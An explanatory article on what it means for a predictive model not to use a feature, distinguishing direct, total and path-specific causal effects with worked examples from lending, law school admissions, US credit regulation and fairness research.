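# What it means for a model not to use a feature: total, direct and path-specific effects

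## Models, inputs and causes: the background

A predictive model takes recorded facts about a person or thing and returns a score, a probability or a decision. A feature is a property of the person or thing as it is in the world, such as an applicant's sex. Builders, auditors and regulators often want to establish that a model does not use a particular feature. When features influence one another, this claim has more than one meaning, and a model can satisfy one but not another.

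Suppose a lender's model receives an applicant's income but not their sex, and that sex affects income, for instance through employers' pay decisions. The model ignores sex in the sense that sex is not one of its inputs, so changing a record of the applicant's sex could not change the score. But the score still depends on sex through income, because if the same applicant had been of the other sex, their income would have been different, and so would their score. The assumption that sex affects income is realistic for the United States, where women working full time had median weekly earnings of $1,089 in 2025, compared with $1,326 for men, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Median weekly earnings were $1,204 in 2025* (2026). The gap in medians alone is not enough to determine how much of the difference sex causes, and these figures exclude everyone who does not work full time.

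US credit regulation recently changed its treatment of almost exactly this case. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes the rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which forbids lenders to discriminate by sex, race and certain other characteristics. Its earlier commentary on those rules (CFPB, 2014) gave the example of a minimum income for an overdraft line of credit, which could lead a lender to reject women at a higher rate than men. Under the "effects test", the law could prohibit such a neutral-looking requirement unless it met a legitimate business need that could not reasonably be met as well by means with less disparate impact. The income requirement would probably have been allowed if it had a demonstrable link to creditworthiness. The bureau removed the effects test in a final rule of April 22, 2026 (CFPB, *12 CFR Part 1002*), effective July 21 (GAO, *Consumer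 Financial Protection Bureau*, 2026). Under the new commentary, the Act applies to a neutral criterion only if it is a proxy for a protected characteristic and someone designed or applied it with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging people on that basis (CFPB, *Comment for 1002.6*).

Neither version of the rule uses a causal definition. The effects test compared outcomes between groups, and the present test depends on intention. The July 2026 change affects what the lender would have to show about its formula, even though the formula stays the same.

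### Causal graphs and structural equations

To separate these meanings, we need a way to write down which features influence which, and the usual tool is a structural causal model. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, follow the computer scientist Judea Pearl in building it from background variables, observable variables and a set of functions. The background variables stand for everything that influences the observable variables without being influenced by them, such as luck, talent and the local labour market. Each observable variable has one function, called its structural equation, which computes its value from its direct causes and its background variables. Once the background variables have values, the equations determine all the observable variables. A probability distribution over the background variables therefore gives a distribution of the observable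 variables across the population.

A causal graph shows the same model without the exact functions. It has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, and no route along the arrows leads back to its starting point. The lender's graph is sex → income → score. Income is a mediator, a variable that lies on a causal path between the feature of interest and the model's output. A missing arrow means that one variable does not directly cause another.

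Two features can vary together without either causing the other. *CAFÉ* (Mazhar and Galhotra, 2025) describes a model that predicts loan defaults from an applicant's income, credit score, home location and commuting distance. Home location and workplace determine commuting distance, so moving home changes it. Income also varies with location, but in this example only because the two share a common cause, so moving doesn't change income. Data on applicants would show both associations, but the correlations alone would not reveal which of the two variables a move would change.

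An intervention, written do(A = a), replaces the structural equation for A with the constant a and leaves all the other equations alone. Variables downstream of A then take the values their own equations give, and variables upstream keep the values they had. On the graph, the arrows into A disappear and the arrows out of it stay. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026), a paper on advice for people who have received an unfavorable decision from a model, compares an intervention to an idealized experiment in which a single factor changes and the change spreads along the causal pathways.

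### Computing a counterfactual

An intervention describes what would happen across a population, or to a person about whom nothing further is known. A counterfactual describes what value a variable would have had for a particular person, whose actual data are known, if another variable had been different. In a structural causal model, keeping the person the same means keeping the background factors fixed. Computing a counterfactual takes three steps.

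1. Infer the individual's background factors from the observed data (abduction).
2. Replace the equation of the variable in question with its new value (action).
3. Recompute everything downstream, using the background factors from step 1 (prediction).

*Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) gives an example of a loan applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a bank balance of $25,000. The model grants a loan when the salary plus five times the balance reaches $225,000. This applicant scores $75,000 + 5 × $25,000 = $200,000, so the model refuses the loan. In this example, people save 30% of their salary, so balance = 0.3 × salary + a background factor.

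To calculate what the score would have been with a salary of $85,000, we first need the background factor. Thirty percent of the actual salary is $22,500, so the remaining $2,500 of the balance must come from the background factor, perhaps a gift from a relative. We keep this $2,500 fixed and change the salary to $85,000. The balance becomes $25,500 + $2,500 = $28,000, and the score becomes $85,000 + 5 × $28,000 = $225,000, which is just enough. The raise adds $10,000 to the score directly and $15,000 through savings.

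Step 1 is rarely this simple. The arithmetic gives a single value for the background factor because the equation is known, the factor enters it by addition, and no hidden common cause links salary and balance. With other equations, several values may fit the same data. Kusner and colleagues allow for this by inferring a probability distribution over the background factors, so the counterfactual is also a distribution. More fundamentally, people seldom know the equations. *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (2020) warns that counterfactuals from a wrong causal model may be inaccurate, and that advice based on them may not work. For example, if this applicant spends every raise, they will be refused again even with a salary of $85,000.

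### The running example

A smaller model makes it possible to follow each definition by hand. It has one feature A, one background factor U and one further feature X:

- A is 0 or 1, each with probability 1/2.
- U has mean zero and is independent of A.
- X = A + U.

The predictive model receives both features and weighs them:

f(A, X) = αA + βX

where α is the weight on A and β the weight on X. For the lender, read A as sex, coded 1 for men and 0 for women, and X as income on some convenient scale. The equation X = A + U then makes every man's income one unit higher than it would have been had he been a woman. That is far cruder than any real labour market, but it keeps the arithmetic short. The lender's model, which does not receive sex, is the case α = 0.

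In this example, learning that A = 1 and setting A to 1 lead to the same expectations about X, with an average of 1, because nothing in the model causes A and U is independent of it. Learning X and setting X, however, have different implications for A. Suppose that U follows a bell curve (a normal distribution) with standard deviation 1. Among people whose X happens to be 1.4, about 71% have A = 1, since a high X is evidence of a high A. If someone instead sets X to 1.4, perhaps with a grant that tops up everyone's income to the same level, the share with A = 1 stays at 50%, because income doesn't affect sex.

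An individual with A = 1 and X = 1.4 has the background factor U = X − A = 0.4. If A had been 0 and U unchanged, this individual's X would have been 0 + 0.4 = 0.4. The average X among people with A = 0 is zero, so the individual would have been 0.4 above that group's average, just as they are 0.4 above the average for people with A = 1.

### A feature and its input entry

The A in f(A, X) is ambiguous because it stands for both a property of a person and a number in the record given to the model. A feature's input entry is the slot in the model's input that holds the feature's recorded value. The entry usually matches the feature, but it can differ. For example, a clerk who types the wrong sex into an application form changes the entry without changing the applicant. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) explains that researchers who study the insides of neural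 networks often use "feature" in another sense, to mean information encoded in a model's activations.

Changing a feature in the world also changes other features and their entries in the model's input, whereas editing an entry directly changes only the data the model receives. The table shows both changes for the individual above, with weights α = 1 and β = 2.

| | Entry for A | Entry for X | Output |
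|---|---|---|---|
| As recorded | 1 | 1.4 | 3.8 |
| Entry for A edited to 0 | 0 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| A different in the world | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

For the lender's model, with α = 0 and β still 2, the three outputs are 2.8, 2.8 and 0.8. If an auditor added an entry for sex and flipped it, the output would not change. But this individual's score would have been 2 points lower if A had been 0 in the world.

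The loan applicant's case has the same structure. If someone edits only the salary entry, from $75,000 to $85,000, the score rises to $210,000 and the model still refuses the loan. To reverse the decision by editing that entry alone, they would have to raise it to $100,000. Karimi and colleagues use this difference between editing the entry and actually getting a raise to criticise a common kind of explanation, which finds the smallest change to the entries that would reverse a decision and offers it as advice. The advice may call for a larger raise than the applicant needs. In other cases, following it doesn't reverse the decision, because a consequence of the recommended action lowers the score again.

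The two kinds of change also belong to separate causal systems. In the world, sex may affect income, or a common cause may affect both salary and savings. Inside the computer, the entries cause the output and no entry causes another, whatever the causal relations between the features. Typing a new salary, for example, does not update the balance. For this reason, *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) uses separate symbols for features and entries in its argument about how to divide a prediction among the model's inputs. Running the model twice is therefore enough to find the effect of editing an entry, but finding the effect of changing a feature also requires the structural equations, or at least a defensible estimate of them.

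The gap between the two can be large on real data. Mazhar and Galhotra trained a model on 24,129 census records to predict income, then retrained it without the column for sex. This follows a rule that Kusner and colleagues call "fairness through unawareness", which counts an algorithm as fair so long as it does not explicitly use the protected attribute, the feature that by law or norm should not affect the decision. Four standard checks that test only the model's response to the entry for sex all gave exactly zero, necessarily, because the model no longer received that entry. Mazhar and Galhotra then switched each person's sex, recomputed the features downstream of it, and measured the average size of the change in the prediction. They estimated that 94% of the original influence of sex remained. The model still received a column on family relationships, whose values include "husband" and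 "wife".

The 94% depends on causal assumptions that the data cannot confirm. Nobody knows the true causal graph behind the census records, so Mazhar and Galhotra assumed an order in which earlier variables can influence later ones: demographic facts, education, family status, employment, and finally working hours and capital. The size of the estimate also depends on the equations they fitted to the data. A finding of zero is less sensitive to errors in those equations, because a model that receives neither the feature nor anything downstream of it gives the same output before and after the switch, however badly the equations fit.

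"The model does not use this feature" can thus mean at least three things, which correspond to effects that Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, distinguished for cases such as sex, qualifications and hiring:

- **No direct effect:** the output stays the same when the feature changes and every other input keeps its value, as it does for the lender's model.
- **No total effect:** the output would have been the same had the feature been different in the world, with all the consequences of that difference, which is false of the lender's model whenever sex affects income and income affects the score.
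- **No effect along chosen paths:** the output does not respond to the part of a change in the feature that travels along certain causal paths, so that the verdict on the lender depends on whether the path through income is among them.

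## No direct effect: the output does not respond when only this input changes

In the lender's model, sex has no direct effect on the score because sex is not one of the model's inputs. When a feature is an input, its direct effect can depend on the fixed values of the other inputs, and Pearl defined two kinds of direct effect that differ in how they set those values.

For a given individual, let Y(a, z) be the output if someone sets A to a and the mediators to z, and let Z(a) be the values the mediators would take if A were a. The controlled direct effect of moving A from a₀ to a₁ uses mediator values z that the investigator chooses:

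CDE(z) = Y(a₁, z) − Y(a₀, z)

The natural direct effect uses the values the mediators would have had before the change:

NDE = Y(a₁, Z(a₀)) − Y(a₀, Z(a₀))

Pearl explains the difference with a drug that causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and aspirin may change how well the drug works. A doctor deciding whether to encourage aspirin during treatment needs to know the drug's effect at a fixed dose of aspirin, which is a controlled direct effect. A manufacturer who plans to remove the headaches needs to know whether the drug would still work if each patient took only as much aspirin as they would take without the drug, which is the natural direct effect. The average natural direct effect is hard to estimate in people because that would mean testing the same patients twice, with and without the drug.

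This obstacle does not arise with a model. If someone edits only the entry for A in an applicant's record, the resulting change in the output is that applicant's natural direct effect, starting from their actual value of A.

In the running example, f(A, X) = αA + βX, both kinds of direct effect equal α for everyone, because moving A from 0 to 1 with X fixed at x changes the output from βx to α + βx. The two kinds can differ when the effect of one input depends on another. If f(A, X) = 2X + AX, a unit of income adds 2 points to a woman's score and 3 points to a man's. The controlled direct effect of moving A from 0 to 1 is then x, so it varies with the chosen income. For men, X equals 1 + U, and editing A from 1 to 0 in their records lowers their scores by 1 on average. For women, X equals U, and editing A from 0 to 1 changes their scores by U, which averages zero, so an auditor who edited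 only the women's records and averaged the results would find no direct effect.

### The legal question behind the definition

Pearl took a sentence from a US employment case as his guide for the natural direct effect. Bethlehem Steel dismissed Cathy Carson, who is white, and she sued for race discrimination, although her replacement was also white. In its opinion of April 22, 1996 (*Carson v. Bethlehem Steel Corporation*, on FindLaw), the federal appeals court wrote that the central question is whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race, age, sex, religion or national origin "and everything else had remained the same". Pearl quotes the sentence from a secondary source, with "been" in place of "remained". He calls his condition for a natural direct effect a literal translation of the court's criterion, with the mediators standing for all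 the individual's other attributes. "Remained" fits that reading well, since it refers to the attributes the employee actually had.

The opinion gives an example of an employer who ranks the staff every year and keeps black workers only if they rank in the top quarter, but white workers if they rank in the top half. A black employee at the 60th percentile loses a job that a white employee with the same rank would have kept. In causal terms, race has a direct effect on the decision only between the 50th and 75th percentiles, because people ranked higher stay and people ranked lower lose their jobs, whatever their race.

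The employer cannot undo this discrimination by later hiring another black worker. Following a Supreme Court decision of the same year, the court reasoned that discrimination law protects individuals, not classes. By that reasoning, an employer whose rule harmed some black workers and helped others could not defend it by showing that the effects averaged out to zero.

Carson lost because she had not raised enough doubt about the company's explanation that she was a mediocre employee who could not get along with her co-workers. Courts have to infer what a supervisor would have done with a different employee. If a model makes the decision, an auditor can instead run the model on the edited record.

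In *Causal Fairness Analysis*, Plečko and Bareinboim (2022) connect direct effects with the wider legal doctrine of disparate treatment, which prohibits using a protected attribute in decisions. One way to prove disparate treatment is to show that a similarly situated person outside the protected class would have fared better. As in Carson's case, the comparison changes the protected attribute and keeps the person's relevant circumstances the same.

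### A function that is constant in one entry

The strictest version of the claim is that the controlled direct effect is zero for every pair of values of A and at every setting of the other inputs. For a fixed model, this is the same as saying that the function is constant in the entry for A. Once someone has set every input, the output is just f(a, x), and the individual's background factors no longer matter. The controlled direct effect is therefore

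CDE(x) = f(a₁, x) − f(a₀, x)

If this difference is zero for all a₀, a₁ and x, then f(a, x) doesn't vary with a, so f(a, x) = g(x) for some function g of the other inputs. Conversely, if f(a, x) = g(x), the two terms cancel and every controlled direct effect is zero. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, call this property the global functional null. They measure departures from it by the largest change in output from editing the one entry, over all settings of the others.

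Showing that a feature A has no direct effect requires only the model's function, not a causal graph or data about applicants. If the model does not take A as an input, A has no direct effect, although it may still influence the output through other inputs. If the model can only be tested from the outside, one pair of records that differ only in A but receive different outputs disproves the claim, while matching outputs prove it only if the tests cover every possible combination of inputs. For example, an auditor who tested the employer's retention rule only on workers at the 40th and 80th percentiles would find no effect of race, even if race changed the output at other percentiles.

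A direct effect on the model's output is also different from a direct effect on the outcome that the model predicts. In *Linking a predictive model to causal effect estimation*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed that the two agree when the model estimates the outcome's probability accurately, its inputs include every direct cause of the outcome and nothing that the outcome affects, and standard assumptions linking the causal graph to the data hold. Flipping a feature's entry then changes the model's output by the feature's controlled direct effect on the real outcome.

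One simulation by Raskutti and colleagues violates the condition about direct causes. The outcome depends on six hidden variables, and the model receives only noisy measurements of them. The prediction function responds to all six measurements, but changing a measurement would not change the outcome. Similarly, a clerk who types a higher income into an application raises the score without making the applicant better able to repay.

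### Tests that can miss a direct effect

Weaker tests can give a result of zero even though the function depends on the entry. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin if and only if they receive the treatment, and for whom the treatment works only together with aspirin. Let t be 1 if the patient receives the treatment and z be 1 if they take aspirin. Recovery is then t × z, and for this patient z = t.

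| Treatment t | Aspirin z | Recovery t × z |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Without treatment, the patient takes no aspirin and does not recover. Giving the treatment while holding aspirin at 0 leaves recovery at 0, so the natural direct effect is 0. The natural indirect effect is the change in recovery when the treatment stays the same and only the mediator, aspirin, moves to the value it would have had under treatment. Giving this patient aspirin without the treatment also leaves recovery at 0, so the natural indirect effect is 0. But if the patient receives the treatment and takes aspirin in response, they recover, so the total effect is 1.

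The natural direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect in linear models, but not in general. Pearl proved that the total effect of a change always equals its natural indirect effect minus the natural direct effect of the reverse change. If this patient starts out treated and someone withdraws the treatment while the aspirin stays, recovery falls from 1 to 0, so the reverse direct effect is −1. The natural indirect effect is 0, which gives a total effect of 0 − (−1) = 1. The controlled direct effect at z = 1 would also have shown the dependence. An auditor of a model that multiplies two entries should therefore edit records in both directions, not only those that start at 0.

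Averages can hide direct effects too. Suppose f(A, z) = Az, where A doesn't influence z, and z is +1 for half the population and −1 for the other half. Moving A from 0 to 1 raises the output by 1 for the first half and lowers it by 1 for the second, so the average direct effect is zero even though everyone's output changes. Partial dependence plots have this weakness because they show the average output at each value of one input, with the other inputs drawn from the data. Raskutti and colleagues point out that the plot is flat for a product of two independent inputs if the second has mean zero. Mazhar and Galhotra avoid the problem by averaging the absolute value of each individual's change, which would give 1 here.

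Comparing the whole distribution of outputs can also miss an effect. If A takes the values −1 and +1 in the same model, half the outputs are +1 and half are −1 for either value of A. The distribution stays the same, but changing A reverses the sign of everyone's output.

Statisticians make the same distinctions about treatments. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) describes a "sharp" null hypothesis, that treatment affects no subject's outcome, and weaker hypotheses, that the distribution of outcomes, or only the mean, is the same for every treatment plan. *Testing Mechanisms* (2024) applies the distinction to direct effects and compares it with an older one between Ronald Fisher's null hypothesis (no effect on anyone) and Jerzy Neyman's (no effect on average). Data can sometimes reject the sharp hypothesis when they cannot reject the one about averages. Researchers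 who study people often have to settle for averages because they see each person under only one treatment. There is little reason to do so for a model, since both outputs are available for every record.

Gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as an entry changes slightly, are another common shortcut. Raskutti and colleagues separate three scales on which a function can fail to depend on an entry:

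- **Global:** editing the entry never changes the output, at any setting of the inputs.
- **Local:** editing the entry doesn't change the output anywhere in some neighbourhood of a particular input.
- **Pointwise:** the derivative of the output with respect to the entry is zero at a particular input.

For smooth functions, the global property implies the local one at every input, and the local property implies the pointwise one. The reverse implications do not hold. The function x² has derivative zero at x = 0 but is not constant near that point. A function that is zero up to x = 1 and rises smoothly afterwards is constant near x = 0 but not constant everywhere.

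If an input A can only be 0 or 1, the derivative with respect to A can be zero even when the output depends on A, and nonzero even when it doesn't. The function A² has derivative 0 at A = 0, but changing A to 1 raises the output by 1. The function A − A² has derivative 1 at A = 0, but its output is 0 for both values of A.

Raskutti and colleagues found the same problem in a small neural network that classifies handwritten digits. They examined ten images of "0", the five on which the network gave the correct answer its highest probability and the five on which it gave its lowest. For the correctly classified images, saliency maps, which show the size of the gradient at each pixel, were close to zero because the network was so confident that small changes to a pixel hardly affected the output. They also used integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a path from a baseline image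 to the actual image, and found large gradients at intermediate points. The near-zero gradient at the actual image did not mean that the network did not use the pixel. Integrated gradients can also miss a dependence, because positive and negative gradients along the path can cancel.

### Duplicated inputs and impossible records

Sometimes an auditor has only a log of past inputs and outputs and cannot run the model on edited records. They can then check for conditional independence: among records that agree on all the other inputs, does the output still vary with A? Raskutti and colleagues prove that this check is equivalent to the global functional null, apart from inputs that have probability zero, under four conditions:

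1. The inputs fully determine the output, with no added noise.
2. The output is an absolutely continuous function of the feature in question, which rules out jumps.
3. Given the other features, the feature has a probability density that is positive almost everywhere on its range.
4. The other features do not determine the feature.

A deterministic model meets the first condition automatically. The third condition is about continuous features, but a similar argument works for a binary one. If both values of A can occur with every value x of the other inputs, the logged output at x is sometimes f(0, x) and sometimes f(1, x). These must be equal for the output to be independent of A. In the running example with a bell-curve U, both values of A can occur at any income, so we could tell from a large enough log whether α is zero.

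The equivalence breaks down when one input duplicates another. In an example by Raskutti and colleagues, X₁ follows a bell curve, X₂ is always equal to X₁, and the model is

f(x₁, x₂) = ½x₁ + ½x₂

The support, the set of input combinations that can occur, is the line x₁ = x₂. On that line the output equals both x₁ and x₂, so it is independent of each input given the other. But the function itself changes with each input; for example, f(0, 0) = 0 and f(2, 0) = 1. The function g(x₂) = x₂, which does not take X₁ as an input, gives the same output as f for every record that can occur.

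Replacing the weights of one half with any w and 1 − w gives the same outputs on the support, so the direct effect of a one-unit change in X₁ could be 0, ½ or 100 without any difference in the log. Similarly, in the aspirin example, the patient's aspirin use always matches their treatment, so a formula that uses only z predicts their recovery perfectly.

Nearly identical features produce similar disagreements between methods. Raskutti and colleagues simulated data with three pairs of nearly identical features and twelve features of pure noise, where the outcome depended on the average of each pair. One method, which retrains a model without a feature and measures how much its errors increase, gave little importance to all six paired features, since the partner of a missing feature supplies almost the same information. Integrated gradients and two methods based on changing or shuffling entries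 gave high importance to both members of each pair. Retraining tests whether the feature is needed for accurate prediction, while the other methods test whether this particular function responds to the feature's entry.

People disagree about whether behaviour outside the support should count as use. One argument against counting it is that if X₁ and X₂ are always equal, models with different weights treat every applicant identically, so it seems odd to say that one uses X₁ and another doesn't. Outputs outside the support may also be close to arbitrary, because the training data contain no examples there. For instance, in the census data that Mazhar and Galhotra used, an auditor who changes sex from male to female but leaves the relationship entry at "husband" creates a record that hardly ever occurs. The model's output for that record may reveal more about how it extrapolates than about how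 it treats real people.

The other answer is to judge the model by the function's response, since the support describes only today's data and can change. Two columns that always agreed may start to differ when one data source breaks or an applicant learns to manipulate one of them. Under the narrower reading, a model with an explicit preference can also pass. Suppose U in the running example never goes beyond ±0.25, and the model is f(A, X) = X + A. Every woman then has an X of at most 0.25 and every man has an X of at least 0.75, so X determines A. The model adds a point for being a man, but a conditional independence test on its log detects no dependence on A, because records with the same X never differ in A.

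The first answer is enough for a claim about the outputs the current population receives, but the second is better for a claim about the function, particularly if the model will be used on new kinds of records. Whoever makes the claim should state which inputs it covers.

If the off-support behaviour has no practical importance, a builder can also end the dispute by removing the duplicate entry. Replacing ½x₁ + ½x₂ with x₂ doesn't change the output on any record that occurs, and the new function passes under both answers. The same repair is less satisfying for the model with the extra point for men. A builder could replace that model with "X, plus 1 if X is above 0.5", which has no entry for A and therefore no direct effect of A, but every man would still get the extra point.

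### Training with a penalty on the direct effect

A model's weights can include a protected attribute's direct effect on the outcome even if the model never receives that attribute. Suppose the real outcome in the running example is A + 2X, U again follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1, and a builder fits a straight line that predicts the outcome from X alone. High values of X are evidence that A = 1, so the best-fitting weight on X is 2.2 instead of 2. The extra 0.2 comes from the direct effect of A on the outcome.

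*Counterfactual fairness: removing direct effects through regularization* (Di Stefano, Hickey and Vasileiou, 2020) defines a fair model as one that does not learn the controlled direct effect of the protected attribute on the outcome, and proposes a way to train one. The model receives only covariates judged to be fair, such as income, and the protected attribute is needed only during training.

Their method first estimates each person's propensity score, the probability of belonging to the protected group given the covariates. In the running example, a person with X = 1.4 has a propensity score of about 0.71 for A = 1. The method then regresses the real outcome on the propensity score and group membership, and estimates the direct effect as the gap between groups at the same score. Splitting this gap equally between the two groups gives a corrected target.

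At each training step, the method fits a similar regression to the model's current predictions and adds a two-part penalty to the usual measure of error. The first part grows with any gap between groups at the same propensity score. The second applies when the predictions vary more steeply with the propensity score than the corrected target does, and would push the weight of 2.2 back towards 2.

The method makes the strong assumptions that no hidden common cause connects the protected attribute, the covariates and the outcome, and that the direct effect is roughly the same for people with equal propensity scores. It also assumes that both groups occur at every combination of covariates, which rules out the duplicated inputs discussed above.

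The clearest evidence comes from 100,000 synthetic records, for which the researchers knew the true equation. Ten covariates affected the outcome but were unrelated to the protected attribute, four carried the attribute's indirect effect, and two were correlated with the attribute but did not affect the outcome. As the penalty increased, the weights on the two irrelevant covariates went to zero and the weights on the other fourteen became equal, as in the true equation. A simpler penalty that pushed the two groups towards equal average scores moved the weights far from their true values.

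The researchers also tested the method on census data, with sex as the protected attribute, and on 71,809 private credit records, with people over 50 and under 50 as the groups. They used logistic regression and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. The table compares training without the penalty to training with the strongest penalty. The group gap is the difference between the two groups' rates of positive predictions.

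| Data and model | Predictive performance | Group gap |
|---|---|---|
| Census, XGBoost | accuracy 0.85 → 0.83 | 0.10 → 0.06 |
| Census, logistic regression | accuracy 0.82 → 0.81 | 0.09 → 0.07 |
| Credit, XGBoost | precision 0.96 → 0.89 | 0.28 → 0.09 |
| Credit, logistic regression | precision 0.86 → 0.85 | 0.05 → 0.04 |

Precision here is the share of people the model approved who did not default. It fell noticeably for the XGBoost credit model, where the share of defaulters among approved customers rose from 4% to 11%. The group gap is only an indirect measure of success, because it also includes the effects through covariates, which the method deliberately leaves in place. The penalty barely changed the logistic regression on credit data. Di Stefano and colleagues suggest that such a simple model may not have been flexible enough to absorb much of the direct effect.

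## No total effect: the output would be the same had the feature been different

The lender's model gives no weight to an applicant's sex, but sex still affects the score through income. The total effect includes this influence. With Y for the output and Z(a) for the mediators' values under A = a, as in the direct effects, the total effect of moving A from a₀ to a₁ is

TE = Y(a₁, Z(a₁)) − Y(a₀, Z(a₀))

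Unlike in the natural direct effect, the mediators change along with A.

For someone with background factor U, X is U when A is 0 and 1 + U when A is 1. Changing A from 0 to 1 moves the output αA + βX from βU to α + β(1 + U), so the total effect is α + β for everyone. When α = 1 and β = 2, the total effect is 3, which matches the earlier fall in one individual's output from 3.8 to 0.8. For the lender's model, with α = 0, the total effect is 2, and all of it passes through income. A linear model has no total effect when α = −β, either because both weights are zero or because they cancel.

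### Averages, distributions and individuals

As with direct effects, "no total effect" could mean that the average output, the whole distribution of outputs or each individual's output stays the same. The three models below show how these claims differ. U follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1, as before.

| Model | Output if A = 0 | Output if A = 1 | Same average? | Same distribution? | Same for each individual? |
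|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1 + A)(X − A) | U | 2U | yes | no | no |
| (1 − 2A)(X − A) | U | −U | yes | yes | no |
| X − A | U | U | yes | yes | yes |

The first model doubles the spread of the scores when A is 1. A lender that approved everyone with a score above 1.5 would approve about 7% of the population if everyone were a woman and 23% if everyone were a man, even though the average score would be zero in both cases.

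The second model produces the same bell curve either way, but it reverses the order of the applicants. Someone with U = 0.4 would score 0.4 as a woman and −0.4 as a man. With a cut-off at zero, half the population would get the loan only as women and the other half only as men.

Kusner and colleagues reject the average version of the requirement because equal approval rates under do(A = 0) and do(A = 1) are compatible with strong discrimination against half of the individuals and in favour of the other half. For a yes-or-no decision, the approval rate determines the whole distribution, so their objection also applies to the distributional version. They add that anyone who denies that such balancing occurs in a particular case is already making a claim about individual counterfactuals.

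Their own requirement, counterfactual fairness, is that for every combination of recorded values x and a, every other possible value a′ of the protected attribute and every prediction y,

P(Ŷ(A←a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(A←a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

Here Ŷ(A←a) is the prediction the person would get if an intervention set A to a. Both sides condition on the same facts about the person and differ only in the intervention. For the person with A = 1, X = 1.4 and U = 0.4, the two predictions to compare are f(1, 1.4) and f(0, 0.4). The definition assumes that it makes sense to imagine the same person with a different sex or race, which some critics dispute.

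Plečko and Bareinboim questioned whether the definition concerns individuals, because it equates two probability distributions. It does for an ordinary model, which computes its output from the recorded entries without randomness. The left side then puts all its probability on the score the person actually received, so the right side must do the same. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Counterfactual Fairness by Combining Factual and Counterfactual Predictions* that the individual and distributional readings agree when A and U are independent and each person's U can be recovered from A and X. The readings can differ if, for example, the model adds separate random noise to the prediction in each hypothetical world. In *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, Silva (2024) dismisses such cases as essentially useless.

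The name does not always refer to this definition. Raskutti and colleagues describe counterfactual fairness as requiring P(Ŷ | do(A = a)) to be the same for every a, which is the distributional version. The model (1 − 2A)(X − A) is fair by that standard, even though changing sex would change almost everyone's score. Zhou and colleagues use "total effect" for the average absolute size of the individual changes, so gains and losses cannot cancel out. An auditor who reports a total effect of zero therefore needs to say which quantity they measured.

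### Building a predictor with no total effect

Kusner and colleagues prove that a prediction is counterfactually fair if it depends only on variables that the protected attribute A does not affect. Checking this sufficient condition requires knowing which variables A affects, but not the equations that connect them. Meeting it would leave the lender's model with no inputs, because the model uses only income, which sex affects.

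The condition allows the model to use causes of the protected attribute, such as the race of an applicant's mother. Kusner and colleagues suggest that anyone who finds this objectionable should add the mother's race to the list of protected attributes. Silva, who co-wrote the 2017 paper, later stressed that this choice is a value judgement for the modeller and was never part of the definition.

As few facts about a person are unaffected by race or sex, Kusner and colleagues describe three levels of assumption, each of which gives the predictor more information than the one before:

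- **Level 1:** use only recorded variables that the protected attribute does not influence.
- **Level 2:** assume that certain hidden variables, such as a student's knowledge, help to cause the recorded ones. Infer a probability distribution for each person's hidden variables from their record, and predict from that.
- **Level 3:** assume that each recorded variable is an exact function of its causes plus an error term. Calculate each person's error term and predict from that.

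In the running example, Level 3 means subtracting the average income for the applicant's sex from the applicant's own income, which gives U. A lender who refuses to record applicants' sex can't do this calculation.

### The law school study

Kusner and colleagues tried the three levels on a Law School Admission Council survey of 21,790 students at 163 US law schools. The task was to predict a student's average grade in the first year from race, sex, entrance exam (LSAT) score and earlier grade-point average (GPA). They used 80% of the students for training and the rest for testing.

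"Counterfactual Fairness" assumes that race and sex influence both the LSAT and the GPA, which rules out Level 1. For Level 2, it assumes a hidden variable, knowledge, that is independent of race and sex and affects the LSAT, the GPA and the first-year grade. For Level 3, it predicts the LSAT and the GPA from race and sex, then uses only the residuals, the differences between the students' actual results and those predictions.

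| Predictor | Inputs | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Full | race, sex, LSAT, GPA | 0.873 |
| Unaware | LSAT, GPA | 0.894 |
| Fair K (Level 2) | estimated knowledge | 0.929 |
| Fair Add (Level 3) | residuals of LSAT and GPA | 0.918 |

The two fair predictors had errors 5 to 6% larger than the full predictor's. Leaving out only race and sex increased the error by about 2%.

To test the full and unaware predictors for counterfactual fairness, the researchers needed the grades students would have had if their race or sex had been different. These can't be observed, so the researchers treated their fitted Level 2 model as the truth and simulated students from it, once with the recorded race and sex and once with one of them changed. They then compared the distributions of predicted grades. Changing race shifted the full model's predictions and, to a lesser degree, the unaware model's.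 Changing sex made little difference to either, because sex barely affected the scores in the fitted model. The weights for sex on the GPA were 0.93 for men and 1.06 for women, and on the LSAT 1.1 for both.

Since this test compared distributions, it could miss changes that balance out across students, so for sex, the nearly equal weights are better evidence than the overlapping curves. The simulation also could not show the Level 2 predictor to be unfair, because it assumed that the Level 2 model is true, which makes the predictor fair by construction. Kusner and colleagues defend this design as the usual one in causal machine learning, where experiments test how a method performs on limited data when its assumptions hold. The simulation provides no evidence that a single hidden quantity called knowledge lies behind the real grades.

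Zhou and colleagues worked out how much accuracy a predictor must lose to be counterfactually fair when A and U are independent and U can be recovered from the record. In these cases, the best fair prediction is a weighted average of two unconstrained predictions, one for the person as they are and one for the person as they would have been had A been different. The weights are the groups' shares of the population.

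Suppose the real outcome is A + 2X. The best unconstrained prediction is 2U for a woman and 3 + 2U for a man with the same U, so the best fair prediction for both is 1.5 + 2U. It is wrong by 1.5 for everyone, which adds 2.25 to the mean squared error. The general formula for this added error is

Var(A) × average over U of (E[outcome | U, A = 1] − E[outcome | U, A = 0])²

In the example, Var(A) is ¼ and the difference in brackets is always 3, which again gives 2.25. The error added by requiring fairness therefore depends on the total effect of the attribute on the real outcome, and is zero if there is no such effect.

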